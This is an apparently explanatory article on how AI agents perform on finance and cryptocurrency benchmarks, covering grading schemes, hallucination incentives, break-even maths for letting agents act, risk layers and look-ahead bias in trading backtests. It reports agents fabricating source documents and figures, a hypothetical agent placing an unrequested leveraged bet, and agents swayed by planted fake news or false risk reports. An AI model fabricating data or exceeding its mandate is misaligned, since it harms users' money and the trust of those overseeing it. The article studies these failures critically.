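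The agents had four tools: a Google search, a search of the SEC's database, a tool that downloads a web page and stores its text, and one that passes stored text to the model. A language model graded each answer against a list of checks, and an answer had to pass all of them to count as correct. One question was how gross profit per car changed at Carvana, a used-car dealer, between 2019 and 2024. Its checks cover the two figures ($2,852 and $7,196), the yearly growth rate (20.3%), two reasons for the increase, and whether the answer contradicts the expert's.

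OpenAI's o3 had the highest average across the nine question types, at 46.8%. When every question counts equally, it scored 51.4%, slightly behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 52.0%. Scores are higher this way because the benchmark has more of the simple retrieval questions, which the models handled better than financial modelling or market analysis. An answer from o3 took about 3 minutes and cost $3.79, compared with 17 minutes and $25.66 for an expert. Bigeard and colleagues give no accuracy for the experts, so it's unclear how often a second analyst would have reached the same answers.

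By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 64.37% on a revised version of the benchmark, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* describes the current version, which has 927 questions, stricter limits on rounding, and two more tools, a calculator and a history of share prices. It gives partial credit, but an answer that fails any "dealbreaker" check scores zero. In June, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.86%, and no model passed every check on more than 46% of the questions. Gemini 4 Argon scored the 65.4% from October, according to LLM Reference's *Finance Agent v2*, which tracks scores on the benchmark.

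The overall score hides large differences between types of question. The table shows roughly what the best model for each type scored in June.

| Type of question | What the agent has to do | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings, general quantitative, general qualitative | Find, compare or summarise reported results | Above 70% |
| Disclosure, market analysis | Follow changes in how a company reports, or explain a share price move | Mid-60s |
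| Adjustments, comparables | Reconcile figures that companies define differently | 45–50% |
| Financial modelling, precedents | Value a company, or work out what buyers paid in past takeovers relative to earnings | At most 23% |

Scores are low on the work with the most chained calculations. To build a valuation, an agent needs many correct inputs and has to know which items the industry normally includes. On one valuation question, the small model GPT-5.4 Nano took 34 turns, and its results were close to the correct ones but outside the permitted margin. Claude Opus 4.7 took 12 turns and passed most of the checks.

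### From a filing to an answer

One question in the current version is whether Centene, a US health insurer, had to pay its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025, and what its medical loss ratio was in each year. This ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer spends on medical care. An insurer owes a rebate if the ratio falls below 80% for individuals and small groups, or below 85% for large groups.

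Vals AI shows one agent's answer in full. The agent took the medical costs and premium revenue from Centene's two annual reports and divided one by the other:

2020: $86,264 million / $100,055 million = 86.2%

2025: $157,702 million / $171,556 million = 91.9%

The grader accepted both ratios, but the agent could have introduced a false figure at several points. It might have used the wrong document or worked without one. In the 2025 tests, Llama 4 Maverick made up documents and then tried to extract information from them. The agent might also have read the wrong line, since the premium figure has to exclude certain taxes and fees. A premium figure 1.5% too large would have put the 2020 ratio below 85% and suggested that Centene owed a rebate. The reader might have missed that error, because the source would have been real, the division correct and the result plausible.

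This agent instead lost credit for its conclusion and scored 60%. According to the answer key, Centene owed no rebate in either year. The agent answered that Centene as a whole was above the thresholds but that some of its plans had owed rebates in both years. It correctly pointed out that insurers calculate these rebates separately by state and type of plan, so its answer may be better than the key. Every question in the benchmark is meant to have a single correct answer, but this one arguably has more than one.

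In the same answer, the agent reported that a Centene subsidiary paid $87.5 million in rebates in Missouri in September 2025, citing a news article, but the article's web address mentions rebates of "1b", which looks like $1 billion. The two figures may cover different periods or plans, but a reader would have to open the article to find out. Vals AI lists only the two conclusions about rebates as missed.

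### Spreadsheets that other people have to use

Analysts often put such figures into a spreadsheet model, which colleagues then check, change and use for decisions. MBABench-2.0, described in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), tests whether agents can build one from scratch. Finance experts wrote its 101 tasks, the longest of which would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. The agent gets a workbook with instructions, assumptions and questions. To pass, it has to answer every question correctly and break no more than a few of the rules for a good spreadsheet, such as stating units and keeping assumptions in one place. Of the 129 criteria, a program checks those for correct answers, and an AI judge applies most of the rest.

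The best of more than 20 agents passed 16% of the tasks. On tasks of medium difficulty and above, the agents' accuracy was below 60% even when the other criteria were ignored. Most of the wrong numbers came from misreading the instructions or from poor professional judgement. One agent, for example, paid staff a full month's salary twice a month.

The pass rate is a strict measure, and other tests of the same skill give much higher scores. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 76.67% on Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* in October. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the benchmark, averaged scores across the criteria instead of requiring agents to meet nearly all of them. Claude Code had the best score on easy tasks, 92.4 out of 100, and Codex had the best on medium-hard tasks, 72.6. An agent can evidently meet most of the criteria on most tasks and still produce few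 workbooks that a firm could use as they are.

One task in the new version shows how a small error spreads. The agent has to forecast a company's accounts for each of 3,653 days, value the company and answer 130 questions. If it leaves a $100 expense out of the cash flow on the first day, every later cash balance is wrong too. Other errors are harder to notice. Excel's function for valuing future cash flows gives the value on 31 December 2026, but the task requires the value on 20 July 2027, 201 days later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, forgetting to adjust for those days would undervalue the company by about 5%, or about $4 million for a company worth $80 million, and the wrong figure would still look reasonable. Only one agent answered all the questions correctly, and its workbook still fell short on quality.

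The quality criteria matter because they determine whether anyone can find such an error. Yen and colleagues found that some agents did their calculations elsewhere and pasted the results into the spreadsheet as plain numbers. The numbers were usually right, but a manager could not trace them, or change the growth rate and see the effect. Another agent added up the wrong quarters and got the expected answer only because the quarterly figures were similar. A grader that compared only the final number would have passed this formula, which could have given a wrong result as soon as the inputs changed.

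### Why models guess

An agent that can't find a figure can say so or guess, and most tests reward guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance, however small p is. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the main leaderboards and found only one evaluation that gave any credit for it, and that credit was minimal.

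The Finance Agent Benchmark also gives a zero both for an answer with a false key figure and for a task the agent doesn't answer in time. The score of 65.4% therefore doesn't show how many of the other answers contained a false figure and how many admitted that something was missing. The difference matters to an analyst, who would lose some time on an admitted gap but might put a false figure in a report.

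Training can have the same effect as testing. Developers often reward a model for correct answers and give it nothing otherwise. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this often makes models worse calibrated and more likely to give wrong answers in other fields. They instead have the model state its confidence, and subtract from its reward the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a model that claims to be certain earns an average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while one that states 30% earns 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09. The model can still give its best guess, but it earns more by stating its confidence accurately.

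*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes a change to the tests. Each question would state a confidence threshold t and tell the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores −6 on average. Stating the threshold matters because the right amount of caution depends on the use. Someone brainstorming investment ideas might set it at 50%, and someone preparing a payment at 99%.

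This removes the reward for guessing but doesn't give a model the ability to judge its own answers, which Rabanser and colleagues found to be weak in most of the agents they tested. Recent models differ widely in how often they invent answers. Signal65, a technology testing firm, asked models questions whose answers were not in the documents provided. Claude Fable 5.1 made up an answer to 0.7% of these questions, Claude Opus 5 to 7.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol to 10.3%. The test only measures whether a model notices that information is missing, so a model that does well on it can still take a real figure from the wrong line.

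### When acting pays

The same reasoning shows when someone should let an agent act on its own answer. Let G be the gain if the answer is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and p the chance that it is right. The average result of acting is

p × G − (1 − p) × L

Not acting gives zero. Acting is better when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to

p > L / (G + L)

This is the confidence threshold from the proposed scoring rule, with the penalty in dollars instead of points.

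If a correct action earns $100 and a wrong one loses $10,000, an agent must be right about 99% of the time (10,000 / 10,100) to break even. An agent that is right 90% of the time earns an average of $90 per action from its correct actions and loses $1,000 from its errors, for a net loss of $910. If a $20 check on each action stopped every error, the agent would still earn the $90 and would gain an average of $70 after paying for the check.

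Few checks stop every error. If this one stops a share c of them, the average is 70 − 1,000 × (1 − c), so it has to stop at least 93% of the errors to break even. A perfect check that costs $20 remains worthwhile as the agent improves, because it prevents more than $20 of losses on average until the agent is right 99.8% of the time.

The formula also shows when an unreliable agent is good enough. In the 2025 results, an answer from o3 cost about $22 less than an expert's, and 51.4% of o3's answers were right. Using those answers unchecked would have saved money only if a wrong one cost less than about $23, roughly the price of having an expert answer the question again. That might be true for a first look at a company, where someone will probably catch a mistake later, but not for a figure that goes straight into a bid.

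The calculation treats every error as equally expensive, but many wrong figures do no harm and a few are disastrous. A firm that one large loss would bankrupt also can't rely on the average over many actions, so it should demand a higher chance of success than the formula gives.

### How an error becomes a loss

The loss from an error, L, is often large in finance because the money moves before anyone can verify the result. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to exchange $10,000 for Canadian dollars. The agent misreads the request, makes a bet with borrowed money and loses everything. The user sees the result only after the trade is over, whereas a client can read a bad report before using it.

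Many transfers are also hard to reverse. Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*, point out that an agent with access to a bank's systems can turn a small mistake into a valid cross-border transfer. The systems treat it as an ordinary instruction from an authorised user. In their tests of 22 models, scores were 15.4 points lower for carrying out a whole financial process than for doing single parts of it. A model that does well on separate questions about payments may therefore do worse at making them.

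A false figure can also do damage more than once, because other people and systems reuse it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a fictional trade. On day 1, a trading agent reads a false headline about an upgrade of the chipmaker Nvidia and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. The agent buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. When a loss prompts a review on day 9, correcting the headline is not enough, because the belief is still in the agent's memory and may have influenced other orders.

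Most false information doesn't change a trade. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, researchers wrote fake financial news and refined it according to how the agent reacted. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 27% changed the trade. L should therefore be an average over all errors, including the many that change nothing.

Legal responsibility can add to the loss. Air Canada had to compensate a customer after its chatbot described a discount incorrectly, and the European Union's markets regulator holds investment firms fully responsible for trading algorithms they buy from others. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has told them to develop procedures for hallucinations and to watch for agents that exceed their authority. Responsibility is less clear when a user's own agent loses their money. Whether anyone must repay them will depend on the contract and the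 country, so Lichtenberg's claim that nobody currently has to may be too sweeping.

Spreadsheet errors can have serious financial consequences even without AI. When Barclays bought assets from the failed bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, a junior associate's mistake with an unclear spreadsheet led it to buy 179 more assets than it intended, according to Poeltl and colleagues. That error was human, and the Air Canada case concerned a single customer's fare, so neither is much evidence of how often agents cause serious financial losses. There is also little research on real incidents. Ren and colleagues found that almost none of the studies they surveyed deal with audits or reviews after failures.

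### A risk layer between the claim and the trade

A false claim does no damage if something stops the action based on it. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) looked for this effect in TradeArena, a simulated trading environment. At each of 52 weekly steps, a language model received prices for the S&P 500 index, Bitcoin and Ether, proposed how much of each to hold, and gave its reasons. A separate risk layer could reduce or block the proposed positions before the simulated trade.

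Xue scored each step for unsupported claims, such as a reference to news that was not in the prompt, or high confidence on weak evidence. With the risk layer on, one of two unnamed models had 18 high-scoring steps and the other had 3. Steps with more unsupported claims tended to have slightly more rejected orders when the layer was off (correlations of 0.14 and 0.26), but were no more likely than others to trigger an intervention when it was on. Xue thinks the layer caught many unsupported intentions before they could turn into failed trades.

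The results support a weaker claim. For both models, the layer intervened at 46 of the 52 steps, so it restrained nearly everything, whether or not the reasons were sound. With only 52 steps, correlations this small could be due to chance. For the first model, the correlation with rejected orders was a little higher with the layer (0.17) than without it. Xue also had no human ratings to confirm that the score correctly identifies unsupported claims.

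Both models also lost more with the layer than without it. The first lost 30.6% with the layer and 16.6% without it, and the second lost 10.3% with it and 8.9% without it. The layer did reduce rejected orders by more than a third and made the largest fall in the portfolio's value slightly smaller. These results show that an intervention can stop a proposed trade without improving the result, but they cover a single year of prices, so they don't show that risk limits lose money in general.

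Another TradeArena experiment shows more clearly what such a layer is good for. GPT-5.5 had to divide a portfolio among 51 stocks, and at one point it proposed positions in Alphabet's two classes of shares that added up to 160% of the portfolio. The prices of the two classes move almost identically, so this was close to a single bet. The layer cut the combined position to 9.5%. A limit on position size applies whether or not GPT-5.5's reasons were true, so the layer didn't have to check them.

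The layer can also give the model false information, because its reports go back to the model. Xue tested this by falsely telling three models that they had committed serious violations. All three became more cautious. The returns of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were about 9 percentage points lower than with true reports, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's were slightly higher. The agents treated the reports as facts, so a firm has to protect the reports from errors and tampering as carefully as it protects its market data.

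### What reduces the cost of errors

Linking every figure to the exact place it came from makes invented figures easy to catch. A program can open the filing, look for the number and reject the answer if it isn't there. The Finance Agent Benchmark already requires agents to list their sources, but a list of three long documents doesn't show which line a number came from. An agent can still choose the wrong line and link to it correctly. If an agent had used the wrong premium figure for Centene, for example, the number would still have been in the annual report. But a link lets a person check that choice much faster, and live formulas in a spreadsheet let them follow the figure from the source to the final result.

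After an error, it helps to have records that let someone reconstruct the decision. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds, including time-stamped inputs, the model's version, the contents of its memory, human approvals and records from outside the firm. In their fictional example, the agent's account shows 3,000 Nvidia shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800. Such records can reduce L by showing which later decisions relied on the same false belief, though they don't prevent the first bad trade. None of the studies in the survey recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Even with records, finding the cause is difficult. In one test on failed runs by groups of agents, the best method identified the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Rerunning the decision may not reveal the cause either, because an agent can decide differently on identical inputs.

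Spending limits reduce L directly. In the earlier example, the agent that is right 90% of the time breaks even when an error costs $900, so a limit below $900 would make it worth using without a check. This works only if the limit doesn't also reduce the gain. An agent that pays routine bills loses little from a limit, because most bills are small. In trading, halving the size of a position halves both the gain and the loss, so the required accuracy stays the same, though a limit still protects the firm from ruin. The limit should apply to the daily total as well as to each payment, because repeated small errors could otherwise add up to a large loss.

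Insurance moves the loss to someone else. Lichtenberg describes a standard for this proposed by researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and other organisations. The user's fee would stay in escrow until someone verifies the work. Agent providers would have to post collateral before handling a user's money, and an underwriter could promise to repay losses in return for a premium. This protects users from a rare disaster, but it doesn't make an action worthwhile if the expected loss exceeds the expected gain. In the example with a 10% chance of losing $10,000, an underwriter would have to charge at least $1,000 per action to cover its expected losses, ten times what a correct action earns. The proposal also depends on estimates of how often agents fail, and the researchers expect accurate pricing to be the main difficulty.

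Human review comes closest to the $20 check in the example. At the rate for the benchmark's experts, $20 pays for about 13 minutes. That is enough to compare a few linked figures with a filing, but far too little to trace the errors in a workbook that covers 3,653 days. The reviewer would also have to catch at least 93% of the errors, and errors such as a valuation for the wrong date are easy to miss because the result looks normal. Programs are better suited to comparing numbers and enforcing limits, and they cost very little per check. Reviewers can then spend their time on questions a program can't settle, such as whether a figure is the right one for the decision.

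## CAIA and cryptocurrency analysis amid misinformation

An agent can usually trust the figures in a company's filing, but much of what people publish about a cryptocurrency comes from someone who profits if others believe it. CAIA, a benchmark from September 2025, has 178 questions about cryptocurrency markets. GPT-5, the best of the 17 models tested, answered 67.4% of them correctly with tools, compared with 80% for a small group of junior analysts. The researchers blame the agents' habit of searching the web instead of using reliable data, which they say exposes agents to misinformation. The habit is well documented, but the results don't show how many errors came from misinformation.

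### Questions that a public record can settle

Dai, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced CAIA in *When Hallucination Costs Millions*. They chose cryptocurrency for three reasons. First, no bank can cancel a transfer, so money sent to a fraudster is gone unless the fraudster returns it. Second, deception is common. In a typical scheme, a group buys a little-known coin, praises it on social media, and sells when the price rises. Third, transactions are recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers store and update together. Anyone can read it, so a grader can often settle a question on which websites disagree.

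CAIA contains 178 questions, selected from more than 10,000 user queries. Each question specifies a date or a block number so that its answer stays fixed, even for quantities that can change hourly, such as the number of coins in a wallet.

The models answered the questions first without tools and then with 23 tools, including Google and Twitter searches, a way to open web pages and run code, and specialised sources of blockchain and market data. Each model had five attempts per question. The headline score uses a majority vote, meaning the answer the model gave most often.

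| Model | Vote, no tools | Vote, with tools | pass@1, with tools | pass@5, with tools | Average cost, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 67.4% | 70.2% | 77.0% | $0.115 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 14.6% | 62.9% | 56.2% | 72.5% | $0.007 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19.1% | 61.2% | 57.9% | 71.9% | $0.010 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 13.5% | 57.3% | 59.6% | 71.9% | $1.114 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.5% | 37.1% | 39.3% | 62.4% | $0.007 |
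| GPT-4o | 16.9% | 30.3% | 50.0% | 55.6% | $0.091 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20.8% | 17.4% | 26.4% | 54.5% | $0.012 |

GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, got only eight fewer questions right than GPT-5 by majority vote, at about a seventeenth of the cost. Tools helped nearly every model a great deal. The exception was DeepSeek R1, whose majority-vote answers were slightly worse with tools.

Without tools, the 17 models scored between 12% and 28%. Dai and colleagues present this as a failure on work that junior analysts do routinely, but an analyst would look the answers up. Training data that ends in 2024 can't include what happened on a blockchain in January 2025, and even for earlier dates, few people write down what a particular wallet held at a particular block. The low scores are more useful as a check on the benchmark, because they suggest that the models had not memorised most of the answers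 and that the scores with tools mainly reflect what the agents found.

The human score of 80% is also uncertain, because it comes from 16 analysts who answered only a tenth of the questions, or about 18. A different tenth could easily have raised or lowered the score by ten points, and the gap between GPT-5 and the analysts is only 10 to 13 points, depending on whether GPT-5 gets one attempt or a vote over several. Comparing the two on the same questions would be fairer.

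### The token-launch question

One question is how many tokens people launched each month on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a cryptocurrency token. The agents had a tool for querying DefiLlama, a service that collects cryptocurrency data and has these figures. An agent only had to make one call, specifying the month (such as January 2025) and the kind of figure (launches).

All 17 models got the question wrong, and none of them tried DefiLlama or any other specialised blockchain tool. They usually began with a Google search, which returned highly ranked but outdated blog posts. When they searched again for the specific month, they found speculation on social media. They then turned to Twitter, where they found what Dai and colleagues describe as coordinated misinformation. They combined these sources into an answer.

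The agents only needed to recognise that a count of blockchain events is the kind of figure a data service would have. They didn't need to reason about markets or see through a clever lie. A person new to the job might also start with Google, but would probably notice that no two pages agreed and ask a colleague where to find the official numbers.

It isn't clear why the models didn't use the right tool. They may default to web search because they were trained on it much more, or they may have failed to infer from the tool's description what it could do. A simple test would be to repeat the question with web search switched off. If the models then called DefiLlama, the cause would be their bias toward web search, and an instruction such as "use a data tool for any figure recorded on a blockchain" might fix it. If they still failed, the more likely cause would be the tool's description or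 too little training in the field.

### Whether misinformation caused the errors

Across all questions, web and Twitter searches made up 55.5% of the tool calls and specialised blockchain tools 35.6%. Dai and colleagues call this a "tool selection catastrophe" because the models relied more on sources that people can manipulate than on tamper-proof records.

The percentages alone don't support such a strong term. Some of the questions are about projects and their plans, for which the web may be the best source. An agent may also need a web search to find a token's address before it can look the token up on the blockchain. Counting the mistaken searches would require deciding which tool suited each question.

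Web search also seems to have produced many of the correct answers. Tools raised accuracy most on questions about how a token's supply works, finding projects, and overlapping topics, and Dai and colleagues attribute these gains largely to ordinary web search. They suggest that the models were lucky, since manipulators have less to gain from lying about obscure subjects. If so, the web was still a fairly good source for much of the benchmark.

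Even with tools, agents scored lowest on questions about blockchain data and market trends. Specialised tools should help most with these questions, so the low scores are consistent with agents neglecting such tools or using them badly. The scores don't show that the agents believed false claims, because an agent can also fail by reading an old page, querying the wrong token or adding up the right figures incorrectly.

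Two other findings in the paper are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Accuracy was 40.7% when agents combined Twitter searches with other tools and 6.6% when they used Twitter alone. But agents may have used Twitter alone mostly on questions they didn't know how to approach and would have answered poorly with any tool. Models that made more tool calls also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.82), but this could simply mean that better models are more persistent.

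*CryptoBench* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a second cryptocurrency benchmark, tested ten models on 50 questions written by professionals in the field. When run as agents, the models had a web browser but no specialised data tools, and they scored between 26% and 42% on simple lookups, with partial credit for nearly correct answers. Guo and colleagues read the wrong answers and often found outdated or unreliable sources, old copies of pages whose figures had since changed, and facts that the agent had found but combined incorrectly. Agents also made unsupported predictions. Most of these errors could happen even if nobody online was trying to deceive anyone.

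The browsing harness may have caused some of the failures. GPT-5 scored 58.8% on simple lookups when the researchers queried it directly, apparently with built-in web search, but only 35.6% as an agent using the browser.

### How to isolate the effect of false pages

Researchers must change only the false pages to measure how much damage misinformation does. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes such a test. The researchers pick a false conclusion for each task and add credible-looking documents that support it to the sources an agent can find. The model, its instructions, its tools and the original sources stay the same, so any change in the agent's conclusion comes from the added documents or from chance.

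Even then, the agent might do worse because it has more to read. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests for this by giving some agents a false passage about their question and others one of four harmless substitutes: meaningless filler of about the same length, a true passage on another subject, a false passage written for another question, or a true passage that supports the right answer. If the filler lowered accuracy as much as the relevant false passage did, the cause would be distraction.

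Experiments suggest that Dai and colleagues are right to worry about false pages. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), models received ten search results about a false claim. They accepted the claim 88.1% of the time when one of the ten documents was fabricated, and at least 98.0% of the time when five or more were. The models in this part of the study had only the search results, whereas CAIA's agents could have checked many claims against the blockchain. Still, the other nine results would have protected few of the agents that didn't check.

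Real search results can mislead agents too. *SafeSearch* (2025) asked an agent about risky medical treatments, first without tools and then with Google. In most of the cases reviewed, the agent was more inclined to endorse the treatment after searching, often because it had read an anecdotal blog. The researchers treated this finding as preliminary and then ran controlled tests to isolate the effect of unreliable pages.

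CAIA has no such control. Someone could add one by saving the pages that the agents found for the Pump.fun question, removing the false ones, and asking the question again. If an agent still gave a wrong number, the error would have come from old pages or from its choice of tool.

### Guessing and systematic error

GPT-5 solved 70.2% of the questions on a single attempt and 77.0% at least once in five attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 39.3% to 62.4%. Dai and colleagues take these gains as a sign that the models guess until they get lucky. Majority voting rarely helped. With tools, it beat a single attempt for three models, made no difference for one and lowered the scores of the other 13. The researchers conclude from this that the errors come from faulty reasoning rather than chance.

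These conclusions can both be true because they can apply to different questions. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions, so pass@1 appears to be the score from a single attempt. On that attempt, GPT-5 answered 125 questions correctly and 53 incorrectly. It got 12 of the 53 right on another attempt and the other 41 wrong every time. About a quarter of its failures therefore depended on chance, and up to three quarters were persistent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share that depended on chance was 38%.

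Bad luck may also explain some of the 41. A model with a 20% chance of solving a question on each attempt fails five times in a row about a third of the time.

Neither measure proves what Dai and colleagues think it does. Voting makes the most common result more common, so even when errors are random, it helps only if that result is correct. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly in the easier half of a test and a 20% chance in the harder half. If a vote is correct when at least three of five attempts are, voting raises the agent's score from 80% to 94% on the easier half and lowers it from 20% to 6% on the harder half.

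| | Easier half | Harder half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Majority vote of five | 94% | 6% | 50% |
| At least one success in five | 99.97% | 67% | 84% |

Chance affects every question in this test, yet voting gains nothing overall.

A gain over five attempts doesn't prove that an agent was guessing. An agent is unlikely to guess the number of tokens launched in a month blindly, even in five attempts. If it gets the number right on its third attempt, it has more likely found a better page or used a different tool. The results without tools are better evidence of guessing, because GPT-5 couldn't look anything up but still got 26 more questions right at least once in five attempts than it did in a single attempt.

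GPT-4o's results cast some doubt on the voting figures. It solved 89 questions on a single attempt and 99 at least once, but only 54 by vote. For each of the 45 questions it solved at least once but lost in the vote, at most two of its five attempts could have been correct. If the attempts were equivalent, a typical one would have solved at most about 72 questions (54 + 0.4 × 45), far fewer than 89. Perhaps something went wrong during the later attempts, such as a data service refusing requests, or the vote counted correct answers as different because they were worded differently.

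Dai and colleagues' warning holds whatever the cause. A person who lets an agent move money on its first answer gets the reliability of a single attempt, so the pass@5 score is irrelevant. But they go too far when they argue that financial decisions don't allow several attempts, because only the transfer is irreversible. An agent can research the same question five times before it pays anyone, and hand the question to a person if the answers differ. This would have flagged at least some of the 17 questions that GPT-5 could solve but got wrong by vote. It wouldn't help when an agent finds the same false page every time.

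### What the scores say about losses

The agents in the tests only answered questions and made no trades or transfers, so nobody lost money, despite the paper's title. Like the Finance Agent Benchmark's score, the published results don't separate false figures from cases where the agent admitted it didn't have the answer.

As a rough estimate, suppose an agent acts on every answer and the action goes well exactly when the answer is right. By the break-even formula, an agent that is right 70.2% of the time profits only if a wrong action loses less than about 2.4 times what a right one earns. Someone who sends their savings to a fraudulent project can lose far more than that. In practice, a right answer doesn't guarantee a good investment, and a wrong answer may not change anyone's decision.

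### The developers' interest and newer results

One of CAIA's four authors, Ryan Li, is chief executive of Surf, a startup that sells an AI service for cryptocurrency research. Surf claims to do four times better than ChatGPT and Grok on cryptocurrency tasks, Garcia (2025) reports in *Surf, an AI platform just for crypto, raises $15 million*. The claim is based on a benchmark that Surf developed with Princeton University, which appears to be CAIA.

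Given CAIA's published results, that claim can be true only against weak competitors. Four times GPT-5's score would be 270% with tools and 110% without them, both above the maximum. Grok 4 scored 20.2% without tools and 44.9% with them, so a service that scored 80% would have about four times Grok 4's score without tools. But customers of ChatGPT and Grok can search the web, so the comparison without tools is of little use to them in choosing a service.

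Surf benefits from the impression that general models can't be trusted with cryptocurrency, which is a reason to be careful with the paper's stronger conclusions. That interest doesn't make CAIA's results wrong, and anyone can check many of the answers on a blockchain.

*LATTICE* (Chan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from the rival firm Sahara AI, compares Surf with five similar services on 1,200 questions, using GPT-5.2 to score the answers. Surf came third with 68 points out of 100, behind Sorin with 75 and Minara with 70. GPT-5.2 had only the question and the answer, with no data to check them against, so a clear, well-organised answer with a false figure could still score highly. In a separate test with human reviewers, Surf came second of seven. The reviewers found serious errors in 49% to 63% of the answers they rejected, depending on the service. *LATTICE* doesn't compare these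 services with ordinary ChatGPT, so its results neither confirm nor refute Surf's claim.

CAIA's published results appear to stop at models from 2025. Its developers promised continuous updates, but Guo and colleagues, who planned to refresh their own questions every month, list it as updated once. The 67.4% score therefore comes from a model more than a year old, and newer models may be better at choosing tools.

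Rerunning CAIA on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 with its original questions would risk contamination, because the models' training data may now cover the dates in those questions.

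## Trading agents tested on past and on future prices

As with CAIA's questions, a model's training data may include the past prices used in a trading test, but it can't include prices from after the training cutoff. In one study, the risk-adjusted returns of five agents built on GPT-4o were less than half as high in late 2024 as in 2021, before the cutoff. A larger test from November 2026 found no measurable skill before or after the cutoff. Live contests avoid contamination, but most last only a few weeks, which is too short to tell skill from luck.

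### How a remembered crash looks like skill

Researchers usually test a trading strategy with a backtest, which runs it on past prices. A backtest has look-ahead bias if it uses information that wasn't available at the time. With an ordinary trading program, researchers can prevent this by giving it only data from before each decision. That isn't enough for a language model, because its training data may include what happened next.

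Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, uses 2020 as one of three test periods. A fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, returned 17.2% that year, although it lost 33.7% between 19 February and 23 March. Suppose an agent holds this fund, sells it on the first date and buys it back on the second. Ignoring costs and interest, its return for the year is

1.172 / (1 − 0.337) − 1 = 77%

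The agent only has to recall two dates. Its stated reasons could also look sound, since the news in February 2020 was full of reports about a new virus. But it would have no such dates to recall in the next crash.

Telling a model to ignore what it learned about later events doesn't solve the problem. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model given companies' earnings calls from 2019 named COVID-19 as a risk, even when instructed to ignore later knowledge. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found the same problem with forecasting questions, and models trained to reason at length were even worse at ignoring what they had learned.

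Many researchers hide company names and dates instead, but models can sometimes work these out from small clues. Prices alone may reveal the dates, because few periods contain a fall of a third in 23 trading days. In another experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, GPT-3.5 judged headlines from a period its training covered, and trades based on its judgements earned more when company names were removed. The researchers attributed this to the model's general knowledge of the companies, which they thought distracted it more than its memory helped. A change in returns after hiding names therefore doesn't measure how much the model remembered.

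### What a date does to a forecast

In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) tested 15 models for this kind of hindsight. Each model received US economic data for one month between 2005 and 2026, exactly as published at the time, and made eight predictions of direction, such as up or down. Jia varied only the information about the date. One version hid the date, another included it, and a third gave a false date five and a half years from the real one.

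The measure is how much more often a model makes pessimistic predictions for 11 crisis months, such as September 2008, than for 36 calm ones. Suppose that without dates a model's predictions are pessimistic 40% of the time for crisis months and 20% for calm ones. If adding the date raises the crisis figure to 70% and leaves the calm figure unchanged, the gap grows from 20 to 50 percentage points. The economic data is the same with and without the date, so the extra pessimism comes from what the model associates with the date.

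The date significantly widened the gap in all six models from 2026 and in four of the five from 2025. It had no significant effect in the three models from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. False dates gave the same pattern. How pessimistic the affected models' forecasts were depended on the false date, even though the data came from another period. This shows that a model has learned something about the period, but not that it has memorized particular prices. The main test also covers forecasts, not trades.

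Jia also estimated where each model's knowledge of market outcomes ends, and found that it ended up to eight months before the cutoff its developer reported. A test that starts after the reported cutoff is therefore unlikely to include outcomes the model remembers. But a study that compares returns before and after that date may count some months as remembered when the model knows little about them. If an agent can search the web for later news during a backtest, the cutoff no longer limits what it can know about outcomes.

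### Returns on both sides of the cutoff

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading systems running on GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023. The systems traded Nasdaq-100 stocks from April to September 2021 and again from July to December 2024. The market rose 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second, but the systems' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second. Their Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above a safe interest rate by how much returns vary, were 51% to 62% lower.

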